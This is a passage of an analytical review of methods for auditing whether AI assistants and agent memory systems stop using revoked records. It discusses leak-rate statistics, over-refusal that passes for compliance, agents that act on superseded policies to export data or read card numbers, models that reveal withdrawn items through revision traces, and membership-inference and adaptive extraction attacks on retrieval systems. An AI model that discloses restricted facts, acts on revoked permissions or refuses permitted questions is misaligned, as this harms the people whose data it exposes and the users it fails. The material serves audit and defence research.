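Both methods appear to work well against leaks, but filtering also appears to greatly reduce lawful retrieval. Tavakoli and Sanderson present the numbers as illustrations of the protocol and don't expect them to carry over unchanged to other search methods, models or kinds of deployment. They chose one simple public system so that others could reproduce it. Some of the numbers need a closer look even for that system.

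### What a leakage rate of 0.5% means

Before the revocation, the assistant was allowed to state every one of these facts, but only 17% of the probes drew one out. The 0.5% should therefore be compared with 17%, not 100%. About five leaks remained for every 170 probes that had worked, or 3%, though with so few leaks the plausible range is about 1% to 7%. The corresponding ratio for filtering is 6%. These ratios assume that the probes that leaked afterwards had also worked before, but the published totals don't show whether they had.

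The low starting rate is puzzling. Before the revocation, about 120 of the 1,000 probes led to an abstention, and roughly 700 produced an answer that the detector did not count as disclosing the fact. Perhaps the search missed the right page, or the model answered with something else. Some families of probe may also have worked much better than others, but Tavakoli and Sanderson don't break the results down by family.

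An assistant can appear to withhold a secret when its search has simply failed to find it. In *MemArena*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested whether personal assistants withhold private conversations from people who shouldn't hear about them. The models leaked heavily when given the relevant conversations directly. They leaked far less when BM25 retrieved the conversations, but in 76.7% of 73 cases the conversation containing the secret was not among the top ten results. *Protection Is Not One Event* describes a similar problem in testing attacks that reconstruct text from embeddings. In one study of clinical notes, the attack recovered almost nothing even from an unprotected system, so a low score for the protected system was not evidence of a strong defence.

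The published uncertainty ranges also don't match the stated method. Tavakoli and Sanderson state that they calculated leakage over all 1,000 probes, counting abstentions as clean, and that they used Wilson intervals, a standard way to calculate a 95% range for a proportion. Recalculating the intervals for 1,000 probes gives narrower ranges than the published ones. Leaving out the abstentions reproduces the published ranges exactly.

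| State | Published range | Range for 1,000 probes | Range without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revocation | 14.7–19.7% | 14.8–19.5% | 14.7–19.7% (150 of 880) |
| After deletion | 0.2–1.4% | 0.2–1.2% | 0.2–1.4% (4 of 735) |
| With filtering | 0.5–2.0% | 0.5–1.8% | 0.5–2.0% (7 of 730) |

If the smaller denominators are correct, leakage over all 1,000 probes was 15.0% before the revocation, 0.4% after deletion and 0.7% with filtering. Citation coverage seems to have the opposite problem, because its definition excludes abstentions but its published ranges fit about 1,000 answers. With abstentions excluded, coverage would be about 73%, 11% and 13% in the same three conditions. These discrepancies don't overturn the main finding that leaks became rare, but they show how easy it is to get a denominator wrong, even in a paper that recommends auditors report all of them.

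There is also no good evidence that deletion stops more leaks than filtering. By the recalculated counts, four probes leaked after deletion and seven leaked with filtering. Even if all four that leaked after deletion also leaked with filtering, the two methods would differ on only three probes. If neither method were better, all three would leak under the same method a quarter of the time.

At rates this low, the detector's errors matter too. If it wrongly flags one answer in 200, it will report about five leaks per 1,000 probes in a system that has none. Tavakoli and Sanderson advise auditors to check their detectors against a small set of hand-labelled answers, but their own results include no error rate. Detectors can also miss leaks. In *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026), the scoring program counted some replies that contained the secret as failures to recover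 it, because it looked in a different part of the reply from the one the prompt had specified. Searching for copied wording wouldn't catch every leak either. In an experiment in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a guard eliminated verbatim copying of 20-token passages (tokens are words or parts of words), but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the last reply, recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

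If the few remaining leaks were real, their source is unknown. The rebuilt index had never held the deleted pages, so the facts must have come from other pages, the model's training or lucky guesses. Answers to yes-or-no probes such as "Was Ana Reyes born in Porto?" are especially easy to guess. The unsupported-disclosure measure would have helped distinguish these sources, but the results table doesn't include it. The low leak rate also doesn't show that the model was unable to state the other facts. It was instructed to abstain without permitted evidence, so it may have withheld many that it could have stated.

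### When refusal looks like compliance

An assistant that refused every question would have a leakage rate of zero. Suppose Dana's company restricts her personnel file, and the assistant then stops answering any question about her, including which projects she leads and who is covering for her. A tester who asked only about her health would conclude that the assistant was complying perfectly.

In the Wikipedia test, by the recalculated counts, deletion reduced leaks by 146 and raised abstentions by 145. Refusals could account for almost the whole improvement, though the two changes may have happened on different probes. Refusing is the right behaviour on a revoked fact, and if anything the assistant refused too rarely. The operator had deleted the page behind every probe, and the model had instructions to abstain without permitted support, yet it still answered nearly three-quarters of the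 probes, mostly without a citation. Other pages may have supported some of those answers. The rest were presumably wrong or irrelevant, since the detector found almost no disclosures.

It matters more whether the model also starts refusing lawful questions, but the published results don't show this. The abstention figures seem to cover only the revoked probes, because the uncertainty range around the 26.5% rate is about five percentage points wide. That width fits roughly 1,000 questions, whereas 8,268 questions would give a range of about two points. For the lawful questions, the table gives only the retrieval score, which would be the same if the model had refused them all. Tavakoli and Sanderson's own protocol calls for a separate abstention rate on lawful questions.

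There is reason to expect refusals to spread to some questions the user is still allowed to ask. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models that write database queries for users with different permissions, and found that models that leaked less tended to refuse too much. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) put harmless questions to several models, including the one in the Wikipedia test, and varied how many of the retrieved documents contained harmful material. That model refused more often as the number rose, and one mixture of harmful and harmless documents doubled its refusal rate. Harmful text is a different trigger from missing evidence, but the result suggests that a filter that changes the retrieved pages can also change which permitted questions the model refuses.

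Pairing questions is a simple safeguard against rewarding an assistant that refuses everything. In a separate part of their benchmark, Zhang and Ma pair each question the assistant should decline, because the conversation never mentioned the subject, with one about something the conversation did mention. An assistant that always refuses gets half of these questions right. For Dana, a tester could pair "Why is Dana away?" with "Who is covering for Dana?" and count a success only if the assistant handles both correctly.

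### The unexplained cost of filtering

Filtering lowered the lawful retrieval score by 22.7%, from 52.3 to 40.4, while deletion left it almost unchanged. Under the procedure Tavakoli and Sanderson describe, the loss can't come from rank substitution, in which weaker permitted pages move up to replace the revoked ones, although they attribute it to that.

Suppose the right page for a lawful question is third in the results, and the filter removes a revoked page from first place. The right page moves up to second, and its score rises from 1/3 to 1/2. A weaker page does enter the list, but at the bottom, in tenth place. In general,

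new rank = old rank − number of revoked pages that stood above it

A permitted page can therefore only rise or stay where it was. All the scored lawful questions have permitted pages as their answers, so the average for those questions should not fall. This holds whether or not the system refills the list.

The two methods should also have produced similar scores. BM25 gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection and adjusts for each page's length relative to the average. Deleting pages slightly changes word rarity and average length, which can reorder the remaining pages, and a move from 52.3 to 52.7 is about what one would expect. Filtering leaves the index unchanged, so the remaining pages should keep the same order.

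Something else must have lowered the score. The filter may have removed permitted pages by mistake, for instance by matching alternative names too broadly. If it dropped the right page for about 23% of the lawful questions, and those questions were otherwise typical, the score would fall by about this much. Alternatively, the scoring may have treated a shortened list as a failure, or the two states may not have used the same questions. The table omits the shortfall rate, which would help to decide between these explanations. Tavakoli and Sanderson say they released full traces of the runs, so other researchers should be able to compare the rank of each right page with and without the filter. Until someone does, the 22.7% figure is poor evidence of how much filtering harms retrieval.

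With other search methods, filtering can make the results worse. Many vector databases find similar texts by following links in a graph and examine only some of the texts. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) explains that filtering after such a search may leave too few results because most of the candidates were forbidden. *Beyond Output Filtering* (2026) measured the effect in an index where deletion had removed 50% to 90% of the records, concentrated in one region of the graph. Repairing the links between the surviving records raised the share of correct results in the top ten by 4.3 to 42.2 percentage points compared with filtering. When the deletions were random, the two methods performed about equally well. An employee losing access to one file is a much milder case than the concentrated deletions, but losing access to a whole department's documents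 could come closer to them.

The same experiment showed a limit of checking search results from outside. After 70% of the records had been deleted, the search still compared each of the 100 queries examined with deleted records, although none of those records appeared in the results. A company that had promised to stop using the records would have broken that promise, even though the search didn't disclose them.

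### Later audits and better comparisons

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, added a state that the Wikipedia test lacked. They studied a model designed to keep facts in an external database instead of its weights. They asked it about a fact with the full database, again after deleting that fact, and a third time with the fact deleted and retrieval switched off. After the deletion, a correct answer without retrieval suggests that the model used its weights or guessed, while a correct answer only with retrieval suggests that it used other entries in the database.

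Across 12,228 tests, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time with retrieval off. With retrieval on, the rate ranged from 0.7% for the model's standard database to 13.6% for databases that Raeesi and Roed had filled with near-duplicates. In one case, they deleted the entry that gave Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States and every equivalent entry under another name, but the model took the answer from a remaining entry for the government's seat. The settings may have made this more likely, because the system returned the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the question.

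With the near-duplicates in place, the model had answered only about a third of the questions correctly before deletion, so 13.6% is roughly two-fifths of what it could answer. Raeesi and Roed also tried six ways of phrasing each question. Average word-overlap scores ranged from 17% to 57% across the phrasings before deletion, but only from 7% to 10% afterwards. A phrasing that works well before a deletion may therefore have no advantage after it, which is a reason to treat corrections based on the elicitation rate as rough.

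Ordinary assistants may leak more from their weights than this small model, which was built to avoid memorising facts and leaked almost nothing that way. The method can still be used more widely. If a product lets users turn search off, a tester can ask the same question with search on and off to learn something about where a leaked fact came from.

A before-and-after difference can also mislead in the other direction. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) tested deletion in five vector search systems. They confirmed that each record ranked first for its question, deleted it, waited for the change to spread through the cloud services, and searched again. In 270 trials, no deleted record reappeared in the top 40 results.

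The researchers argue that the deleted records still left a trace, but their main experiment probably shows only that the records were gone. They averaged the embeddings of the top five results before and after each deletion. The average moved by a median distance of 0.152 when they deleted the top record, but only 0.041 when they deleted a similar record from outside the top five. Removing one of five items normally changes their average, whether or not the item leaves a trace. The shift was exactly the same when the researchers rebuilt the index from scratch without the record, even though the rebuilt index had never contained it.

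Comparing the assistant with a system that never held the record would settle such questions. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, made this comparison for an assistant's memory of past conversations. After an exchange was deleted from memory, the model gave the deleted answer in 15 of 96 conversation histories. When the exchange had never been in memory, the model still gave that answer in 13 of 96, so most of the apparent leaks after deletion would probably have happened anyway. When Ramesh left the exchange in memory and only told the model to forget it, it gave the answer in 54 of 96.

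### What an outsider can reproduce

A tester with an ordinary account on a commercial assistant can measure answer leakage and abstention, and count citations if the product shows them. Many products hide the ranked list of pages given to the model. Without that list, the tester can't calculate retrieval exposure, shortfalls or the lawful retrieval score, or check whether an uncited page supported a leaked fact. For lawful questions, the tester can instead check whether the answers are still correct, which is closer to what users care about and also captures refusals.

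The three states are harder to reproduce. A customer can restrict or delete its own test document, but it usually can't choose how the provider carries out the change or prevent model updates in the meantime. An affected person often learns of a problem only after the revocation, when it is too late to ask the questions in the "before" state. If someone else still has permission, their account can provide a substitute baseline.

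Tavakoli and Sanderson propose three conditions, which they call adoption gates, for deciding whether a system is ready to use:

- **Retrieval:** no revoked record may appear within a stated number of results before the operator turns on answer generation, and the operator must also report how well lawful retrieval works.
- **Answers:** disclosure must be close to zero, and the assistant must abstain when it can't state the fact.
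- **Citations:** the operator must report all denominators, and nobody should act on citation-based measures when few answers have citations.

The outcome of the retrieval gate depends on how many results the operator checks. If the operator checks only the top ten, a revoked page in eleventh place passes, though a slightly different question might bring it into the top ten. The gate for answers has no numerical threshold, so the operator must decide how close to zero is close enough and run enough probes to measure it. The Wikipedia system's citation measures after revocation would be unusable under the citation gate, because only about a tenth of its answers cited anything.

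An outsider can check the retrieval gate only if the product displays its full search results. Testing the answer gate doesn't require those results, so a customer or researcher can do it on most products if they have a baseline and a set of permitted questions to ask alongside the revoked ones.

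## Experiments on agent memory and on documents that agents write

People wrote most of the documents in the retrieval experiments, but agents also save notes about what users tell them, summarise old conversations and draft reports for other people. When someone withdraws a record, these texts may still contain information from it.

### Marking a record instead of deleting it

An agent memory system stores what an agent learns in one session and returns it in later ones. When a new fact contradicts an old one, many of these systems keep the old record and mark it invalid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, call this soft revocation. Soft revocation lets a company check later which rule applied on a given day, and it preserves the old record if an update was a mistake. But the mark has no effect unless some part of the system checks it every time the agent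 reads from memory.

Suppose Dana's company once let its assistant tell colleagues why someone was on leave, but has since forbidden it. Under soft revocation, both rules remain in memory, with the old one marked as revoked. A search for the leave policy may return both, because they cover the same subject. Applications commonly pass the agent only the text of each record, without the mark or the date, so the agent reads two contradictory rules and can't tell which is in force.

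Shen and colleagues tested five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep (which runs on the same engine), mem0, langmem and cognee. In each of nine scenarios, they stored an old policy that permitted something harmful and a new one that prohibited it. One old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and another let agents read full card numbers aloud. They then asked an ordinary question, gave the agent the closest matches from memory, and had it choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran each scenario ten times with each of nine models.

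The researchers filled the memory in two ways. In direct insertion, they wrote the old and new policies in the system's own format and, where the system allowed it, marked the old one as no longer in force. In indirect insertion, they told the system in plain text that the policy had changed, and the system had to work out that the old one no longer applied.

The systems failed in three ways:

- **The system never recorded the revocation.** Given plain text, cognee, langmem and mem0 stored both policies in all nine scenarios without marking the old one.
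- **The system recorded it but hid it from the application.** Zep marked old policies in six scenarios but left the mark out of everything it returned, so an application had nothing to filter by.
- **The system showed the mark but didn't enforce it.** Graphiti returned the old policy along with its mark, and left the application to act on it.

Shen and colleagues could measure the whole path from stored record to action for only one kind of failure, the failure to enforce a visible mark on a record. They measured it in Graphiti with its default settings and in mem0 with its default filter, which withholds expired records, switched off. With the filter on, mem0 returned none of the marked policies, and agents took no unsafe actions. The mem0 failures therefore show what the filter prevents, but they are little evidence of how mem0 behaves as most customers would first install it.

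Both configurations returned the old policy in all 81 combinations of scenario and model, and ranked it above its replacement. The models played no part in the search, so only nine of the searches per configuration were different. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1%. When a filter removed marked records before the agents read them, agents never took the unsafe action. Telling the agents to disregard superseded facts only lowered the rate to 37.2%, presumably because they still couldn't tell which facts those were.

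The 43.1% figure depends heavily on the set-up. Agents took the unsafe action 81.0% of the time in the four scenarios whose instructions contained no relevant prohibition, and 12.9% of the time in the five whose instructions explicitly forbade it, though the two groups also differed in other ways. The figure also comes from direct insertion. When Graphiti had to detect the change from plain text, the rate was 10%. On Zep, which had no usable filter, it was 45%.

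### Acting on an old rule and disclosing a restricted fact

None of these percentages is a leak rate, because the old policies were outdated but not secret. An agent that approves a release because one reviewer agreed has used the old rule, perhaps without mentioning it. Another agent might quote the old rule on card numbers when asked, but still refuse to read out a number.

The finding about retrieval applies to restricted facts. If a memory system returns Dana's withdrawn medical note to the agent, the agent could repeat it. Shen and colleagues didn't measure how often an agent would do so.

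In two scenarios, the unsafe action was a disclosure. Agents chose to export personal data to outside vendors in 94.4% of trials and to read out a card number, which their instructions forbade, in 13.9%. They only selected an action, so no data moved. In a follow-up on Graphiti, the researchers gave agents simulated tools and an invented secret. In the scenario designed to test disclosure, the secret reached a report or an outgoing channel in 9 of 90 trials, and in none with the filter on. An outdated permission can therefore lead an agent to disclose a different record that nobody had revoked.

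### Copies in the agent's own words

An agent that follows an old rule may also save a note of what it decided. The filter does not remove this note because it is new and has no mark. Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti by saving unsafe decisions and giving a new agent a related task with the filter on. The new agent chose the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs when they saved each decision as an explicit record. When they instead passed the decisions through Graphiti's normal intake, Graphiti stored only 12% of them, and the rate of unsafe actions was 7.5%.

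A second agent is also a poor check on the first if both read the same memory. With no filter, a reviewing agent that never saw the first agent's proposal chose the same unsafe action in 96.3% of the cases where the first agent chose one. When the first agent's decision wasn't saved, the figure was 81.7%.

Copies can survive even when someone properly deletes the original. Saleh and colleagues told an agent an invented code, had the system write a summary, deleted the original message and then asked for the code. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave it in about two-thirds of cases. A matched agent that had never received the code never produced it, which rules out guessing. The summary was the stored messages joined word for word, so the experiment shows that an agent can reveal deleted information from a surviving copy, but not how often commercial products leave one.

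In a variation, memory held only the code's three parts, in separate records, with a public rule for joining them. Three models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases, although searching the memory for the complete code would have found nothing. Recovery fell to zero when the researchers also removed or rebuilt everything derived from the deleted message. They could do this because they had a complete record of which text came from which message. Many systems have no such mechanism. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, systems usually handle forgetting by giving older records less weight, so the records stay in memory and can still be retrieved with the right question.

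### Revision traces

An assistant can remove a fact from a document and then disclose it while reporting the change. In one test task, a user asks for a Saturday schedule to send to Sam, adds a relative's fertility appointment, and then withdraws it. One model left the appointment off the schedule but opened its message to Sam by saying it would "leave the Maya IVF retrieval out".

*Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) calls this a revision trace, meaning a statement in the delivered text that the assistant removed, excluded or replaced something. An identifying trace names the item, as in Sam's message. A descriptive trace gives only the item's category, such as "the medical detail", and a process-only trace reveals only that something changed.

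In one experiment, six models received 100 writing tasks, both as chats and as agent tasks with files to read. In the revocation condition, the user asked for an item and then wrote, "Actually, don't mention that one." In the matched control, the user ruled out the same item from the start. After a revocation, 56.9% of chat replies and 50.3% of agent replies contained a trace of the item. Across chats and agent tasks combined, the rate was about 54% after a revocation and 38% in the control, so much of the effect comes from telling a model to leave something out, whenever the user says it. The detector also flagged 24.5% of replies when the user had excluded nothing.

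To measure disclosure, Zhang and colleagues gave another model only the finished text and asked what, if anything, the writer had deliberately left out or replaced. The model named the withdrawn item for 13.7% of chat replies and 13.4% of agent replies, compared with about 5% in the control. Because the question suggested that something might be missing, these rates are a better estimate for a suspicious recipient than for a casual one.

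A further comparison, using chats with four of the models, separates the effect of a late instruction from that of withdrawing something already mentioned.

| What the user did | Replies with a trace | Item recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded the item at the start, then added neutral messages | 33.2% | 4.3% |
| Excluded the item in the last message | 48.7% | 5.9% |
| Asked for the item, then withdrew it | 64.6% | 14.7% |

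A late instruction makes models more likely to mention the edit, but recovery rises mainly when the user has introduced the item and then withdrawn it. The traces also account for nearly all the recoveries. The reader identified the item in 303 of 1,239 replies from the main experiment. That number fell to 24 when the researchers deleted the sentence containing the trace, but only to 293 when they deleted an unrelated sentence of similar length.

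Most traces were in the remarks before or after the document, so a user who copied only the document would leave them behind. Outside the laboratory, Zhang and colleagues found traces in 2,363 of 26,753 replies to revision requests (8.8%) in three collections of public conversations.

This kind of revocation differs from an access change because the user who withdraws the item is still allowed to know it, and only the recipient is not. If human resources asks an assistant to remove Dana's heart condition from a team briefing, the company should check everything the team receives, including the covering message, because the assistant could leave the condition out of the briefing but name it in the message.

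### What a clean result is worth without a positive control

Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, found no use of revoked evidence. Chu added another patient's pharmacy record to public intensive-care records. After the agent had used the file once, Chu revoked the added record as misfiled and asked the agent to list the patient's medication. One version of the agent reread the current documents each time, while three others kept notes and updated them after the revocation. Across two small models, none of the 288 lists made after a revocation included the revoked drug.

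However, Chu ran no positive control in which the revocation deliberately failed, to see whether the drug would then appear. Every version of the agent removed the revoked record or the notes derived from it before making the next list, so the result confirms that the software removed what it was supposed to. It doesn't show what the models would have done with a revoked note that was still in memory, the situation in which the agents in Shen and colleagues' experiment went wrong.

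Without the control, the elicitation rate, meaning how often a leftover drug would appear in a list, is also unknown. If it were 5%, the 20 lists in each of Chu's largest groups would all look clean 36% of the time even if the revocation had failed completely. If it were 100%, 20 clean lists would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 16.8%, the upper end of Chu's 95% range. Chu doesn't combine the 288 lists into a tighter limit, because many come from the same patients.

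Two other parts of the experiment suggest that the test could have detected a failure. When a second, permitted record supported the same drug, the agent still listed it for 18 or 19 of 20 patients, so the question usually got the agent to list a drug that was in its memory. Chu also deliberately caused a failure for a different event by keeping the agent's old notes after a new record changed a drug's dose. Both models then listed the outdated dose for 8 of 13 patients.

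If a failed revocation were as visible as an outdated dose, 20 lists would almost certainly reveal a complete failure, though they could still miss one that affected up to about 27% of cases. But an outdated dose and a revoked drug may not appear equally often, so the revocation test itself needs to include a deliberate failure. Shen and colleagues did this for mem0 by running it on identical data with the filter on and off. In 39 of the 81 combinations, agents became unsafe only when the filter was off.

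A tester who can't switch off a safeguard can at least check that the agent stored a fact and would otherwise have repeated it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 long dialogues, each written in two versions. In one version the user asks the agent to forget certain things, and in the other small talk replaces those requests. The researchers ask the same questions after both, and a memory system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it still recalls that fact in the version without the request. They also ask about unrelated facts, so a system that erases everything fails.

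None of the six memory systems tested fully satisfied more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). Some systems revealed the fact only under simple attacks, such as role-play, and others deleted far more than the user had asked, so not every failure was a disclosure.

Saleh and colleagues' experiment has a different gap. They ruled out guessing by testing an agent that was never told the code, but they did not test a matched agent that kept the original message. It is therefore unclear whether deleting the message reduced recall, since the agent might have given the code in only two-thirds of cases anyway.

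### What an outsider could have seen

| Experiment | Visible from outside | Visible only to the experimenters |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, old policies | The agent's choice | The records returned from memory, their order and, for Zep, the mark |
| Saleh and colleagues, deleted codes | The agent's replies | The surviving summary and the messages it came from |
| Zhang and colleagues, revision traces | The text sent to the recipient | The drafting conversation and the item withdrawn |
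| Chu, misfiled records | The medication list | The notes given to the model and the source of each |
| Xie and colleagues, requests to forget | Answers in new sessions | The matched dialogue without the request |

A company that builds its own agent on one of these memory systems would see more than an ordinary user. It could check the marks on the records that Graphiti returns, but Zep would return only the text, so Shen and colleagues had to read Zep's marks directly from its database.

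An ordinary user could still reproduce some of the comparisons on a product with memory. They could tell the assistant the same invented fact on two new accounts, ask it to forget the fact on only one of them, and never mention the fact on a third. They would then ask the same question about the fact on all three. The account with no request to forget shows whether the question can bring up a remembered fact, and the third account shows whether the assistant can guess the answer. If the assistant repeats the fact after being asked to forget it, the user has found a failure, but can't tell whether the fact came from an unmarked record, a summary or an old conversation.

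An unsafe action is harder to interpret from outside than a repeated fact. Someone who saw an agent approve a release after one review couldn't tell whether it had followed the old policy or judged badly. Shen and colleagues could tell because the same models never made that choice without the old policy.

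## Planted facts and tests for hidden use of a record

If the assistant tells Dana's teammate that Dana has a heart condition, the restricted file is the first source to suspect, but the answer could read the same if the fact came from a colleague's email, the model's training or a guess.

Models often answer correctly without the document. In a test reported in *Protection Is Not One Event*, four open models answered 64 questions about Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. Their answers contained on average 23% to 33% of the expected content with no documents, and 81% to 91% with the right document. So when a model has the document, roughly a third of what it gets right might not depend on it.

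A planted fact rules out most of these explanations. The tester writes a memo about something that doesn't exist, with a sentence such as "The access code for the Harwood archive is 482915", and uploads it. No email, web page or training set contained that sentence beforehand. If the code appears in an answer, it came from the memo, a copy of the memo, or a lucky guess.

### The odds of guessing a random code

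There are a million six-digit codes, from 000000 to 999999. If software picks one at random, any single guess has a one-in-a-million chance of matching it, however the model arrives at its guesses. Over 1,000 probes with one guess each, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000. A single appearance of the code is therefore strong evidence that the assistant had access to it.

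The calculation fails if a person picks the code, because people choose predictable ones such as dates and 123456. It also fails if an answer can list fifty codes, which amounts to fifty guesses, or if the question contains the code. *ContextLeak* (2025), which audits methods for keeping a model's context private, plants a random string of 64 hexadecimal digits, too long to guess. But its sample question supplies the string and asks the model whether the hidden context contains it. A blind guess at a yes-or-no question is often right, so the tester has to compare the answers with those from a system that doesn't hold the string.

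### Asking from three accounts

The full test uses one account that keeps its permission, one that loses it, and one that never had it. The memo should contain two codes, each for a different invented archive.

1. **Plant.** Upload the memo and give the first two accounts access.
2. **Confirm.** Once the index has refreshed, ask for both codes from the permitted account and from the account that never had access. From the account about to lose access, ask for the first code only.
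3. **Revoke.** Remove that account's access and note the time.
4. **Ask again.** Ask for both codes from all three accounts, in new conversations and in mixed order, and repeat this over the following days.

The test needs a second code because the revoked account received the first while it was still entitled to it, and the assistant may repeat that code from the chat history. If the account can later obtain only the first code, the likely source is its history or saved memory. If it can also obtain the second, the assistant is still reading the memo or a copy of it.

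| Still permitted | Revoked | Never permitted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | No code | No code | The revocation works for these questions |
| Code | Code | No code | An outdated permission, a cache or the revoked account's own history |
| Code | Code | Code | The memo or a copy is open to everyone, so the problem goes beyond this revocation |
| Code | No code | Code | The account that never had access has another route, such as a sharing link |
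| No code | No code | No code | None: the question or the search has stopped working |
| No code | Code | Either | Old history or an intermittent fault; repeat the test |

Each cell is a count. Suppose the permitted account gets the code in 45 of 50 answers and the revoked account gets it in none of 50. If the probes are independent, these counts rule out a failure rate above about 6.5%, by the formula given earlier. When the revocation is a deletion, no account remains permitted, so the tester needs to keep a second memo of the same kind in place and ask for its code as the positive control.

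*Who Stole Your Data?* (2025) makes a similar comparison between whole systems. It tests a method for detecting unauthorised use of documents on some RAG systems that have the planted documents in their collections and others that don't. An outsider can't build a copy of a commercial product that lacks one memo, so the account that never had access has to serve as the comparison. Planted content also works on live products, as the "Project Bunny" check and Cloudflare's test domains in the next section illustrate.

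The operator can plant text as well. In *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026), the system adds meaningless strings to the chunks it retrieves and treats any such string in an answer as a violation. This catches copying, but a model that paraphrases the chunk could leave the string out.

### How planted documents differ from real ones

A planted memo is usually a single new file with one simple permission, whereas Dana's file has copies in emails and briefings, and permissions from three nested folders and an old sharing link. A clean result for the memo is good evidence that the index picked up the permission change, but weak evidence that the assistant would withhold copies of a file like Dana's. Before the revocation, the tester can make the memo more like Dana's file by having a permitted colleague forward it, discuss it in a chat and ask the assistant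 to summarize it.

A model has to reproduce a code digit by digit to reveal it, but it can reveal a heart condition with a hint. A filter that looks for passwords might also block a six-digit code and let a diagnosis through. A combination of more natural details can be just as hard to guess as a code. If the memo gives an invented employee a home town, a former employer, a hobby and an allergy, each picked at random from a list of 50, the chance of guessing all four is one in 6.25 million. One correct detail proves little, because the chance of guessing it is one in 50.

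How easily an attacker can extract a hidden fact also depends on the kind of document. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports an experiment in which an attacker asked three adaptive questions. With the same guard in place, one model revealed 62.7% of the hidden facts in Wikipedia articles but only 24.4% of those in scientific papers. The samples were small (25 articles and 15 papers), but an elicitation rate measured on short memos still shouldn't be used as an estimate for medical files.

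### Use that leaves no fact in the answer

A provider could also break a promise by training on customers' uploaded documents, even if the model never repeats a sentence from them. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) tests a way to detect this when the training uses reinforcement learning, which tends to change how a model responds more than which facts it can recite. The auditor puts a rare marker in some documents and gives good ratings to answers about them that have an odd stylistic feature, such as a particular run of emojis. If the provider trains on the documents together with the ratings, the model should become slightly more likely to produce the emojis when it sees the marker.

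To measure the test's error rates, Chen and colleagues trained 50 models that followed the rule and 50 that broke it for each of two tasks. With a false alarm rate of 10% among the compliant models, the test caught 67% of the violators on one task and 60% on the other. This is a weak signal, even though the set-up favored the auditor. About 1% of the training examples came from the auditor, which might mean hundreds or thousands of rated conversations. The auditor could also read the model's probability for each token, which many products don't show.

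### Testing for a real record

Someone who learns of a problem after the revocation can't plant anything, but they can still test for a real document by membership inference. For a retrieval system, this means working out from its answers whether a particular item is in its collection. Researchers mostly study this as an attack. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 works on RAG security and lists two that adapt the method to privacy auditing or to tracing sources. The tester needs a copy of the document, which a publisher or the subject of a record will often have.

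Mu and colleagues describe how answers tend to be more accurate and more consistent when the collection contains what the question is about, and the test relies on this difference. In some designs, testers ask outright whether a passage is in the context, or supply half the document and ask for the rest. Operators can easily spot such questions. Newer designs use ordinary-looking questions that should be hard to answer without the document.

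In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) have a language model write 30 yes-or-no questions from the document. They put a short description of the document's subject before each question so that the search finds the document if it is in the collection. Each correct answer adds a point to the score, and each "I don't know" lowers it. A score above a threshold counts as a detection. The tester sets the threshold using similar documents known not to be in the collection, which fixes the rate of false alarms.

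In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) replace the 30 questions with five open ones. They split each answer into sentences and check whether the document supports any of them, using an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. Abstentions again count against membership. Both teams tested the same four open models on three collections of scientific and medical documents, though with different search settings.

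| Design | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues, 30 yes-or-no questions | 26–91% | 51–99.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, five open questions | 31–91% | 45–97% |

The ranges are so wide because results depend heavily on the model and the collection, and an outsider may know neither. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the yes-or-no design with only five questions. At 1% false alarms, it detected nothing in 11 of 12 settings, which they call a critical failure. Much of this is probably because a model that guesses blindly gets all five questions right one time in 32, so even requiring a perfect score would give about 3% false alarms. The design doesn't have this problem with its intended 30 questions.

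False alarms arise when the assistant can answer without the document, either because the model already has the knowledge or because a similar document is in the collection. One of Naseh and colleagues' sample questions is whether spherical robots typically have a sealed outer shell, which a model could well answer without any document. They removed near-duplicates of the absent documents from the collections, but a company's store is full of drafts and forwarded copies, so false alarms could be more frequent there.

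A clean result can also be misleading. The questions in such a test all resemble one document much more than any other. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that uses this pattern to detect the questions and hide the document from the model. An operator using this defence might pass the audit while the document still shapes answers to ordinary questions. Nguyen and colleagues found that the defence also flagged up to 88% of harmless questions, so an operator may hesitate to switch it on.

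### Tracing a statement to its source

Membership inference tests only whether a record is in the collection. In *SMA*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) try to determine whether information came from the model's original training, from retrieval, or from neither. Their auditor must be able to switch retrieval on and off. With retrieval on and again with it off, the method garbles random words of the input and estimates how much each word matters from the changes in the output. It works best with about 60 to 80 such variations. A word whose influence shifts markedly between the two settings probably depends on retrieved material.

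The evidence for the method is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. For text, the "accuracy" that Sun and colleagues report measures how similar the text they attribute to retrieval is to the text the system retrieved, not the share of sources they identified correctly. They give ordinary error rates only for systems that retrieve images, where the method found 60% to 80% of the members and wrongly flagged 8% to 35% of the non-members, depending on the model. The published rule for "neither" requires a number that is at least 0.1 and below −0.1, which is impossible, so the two limits were presumably swapped.

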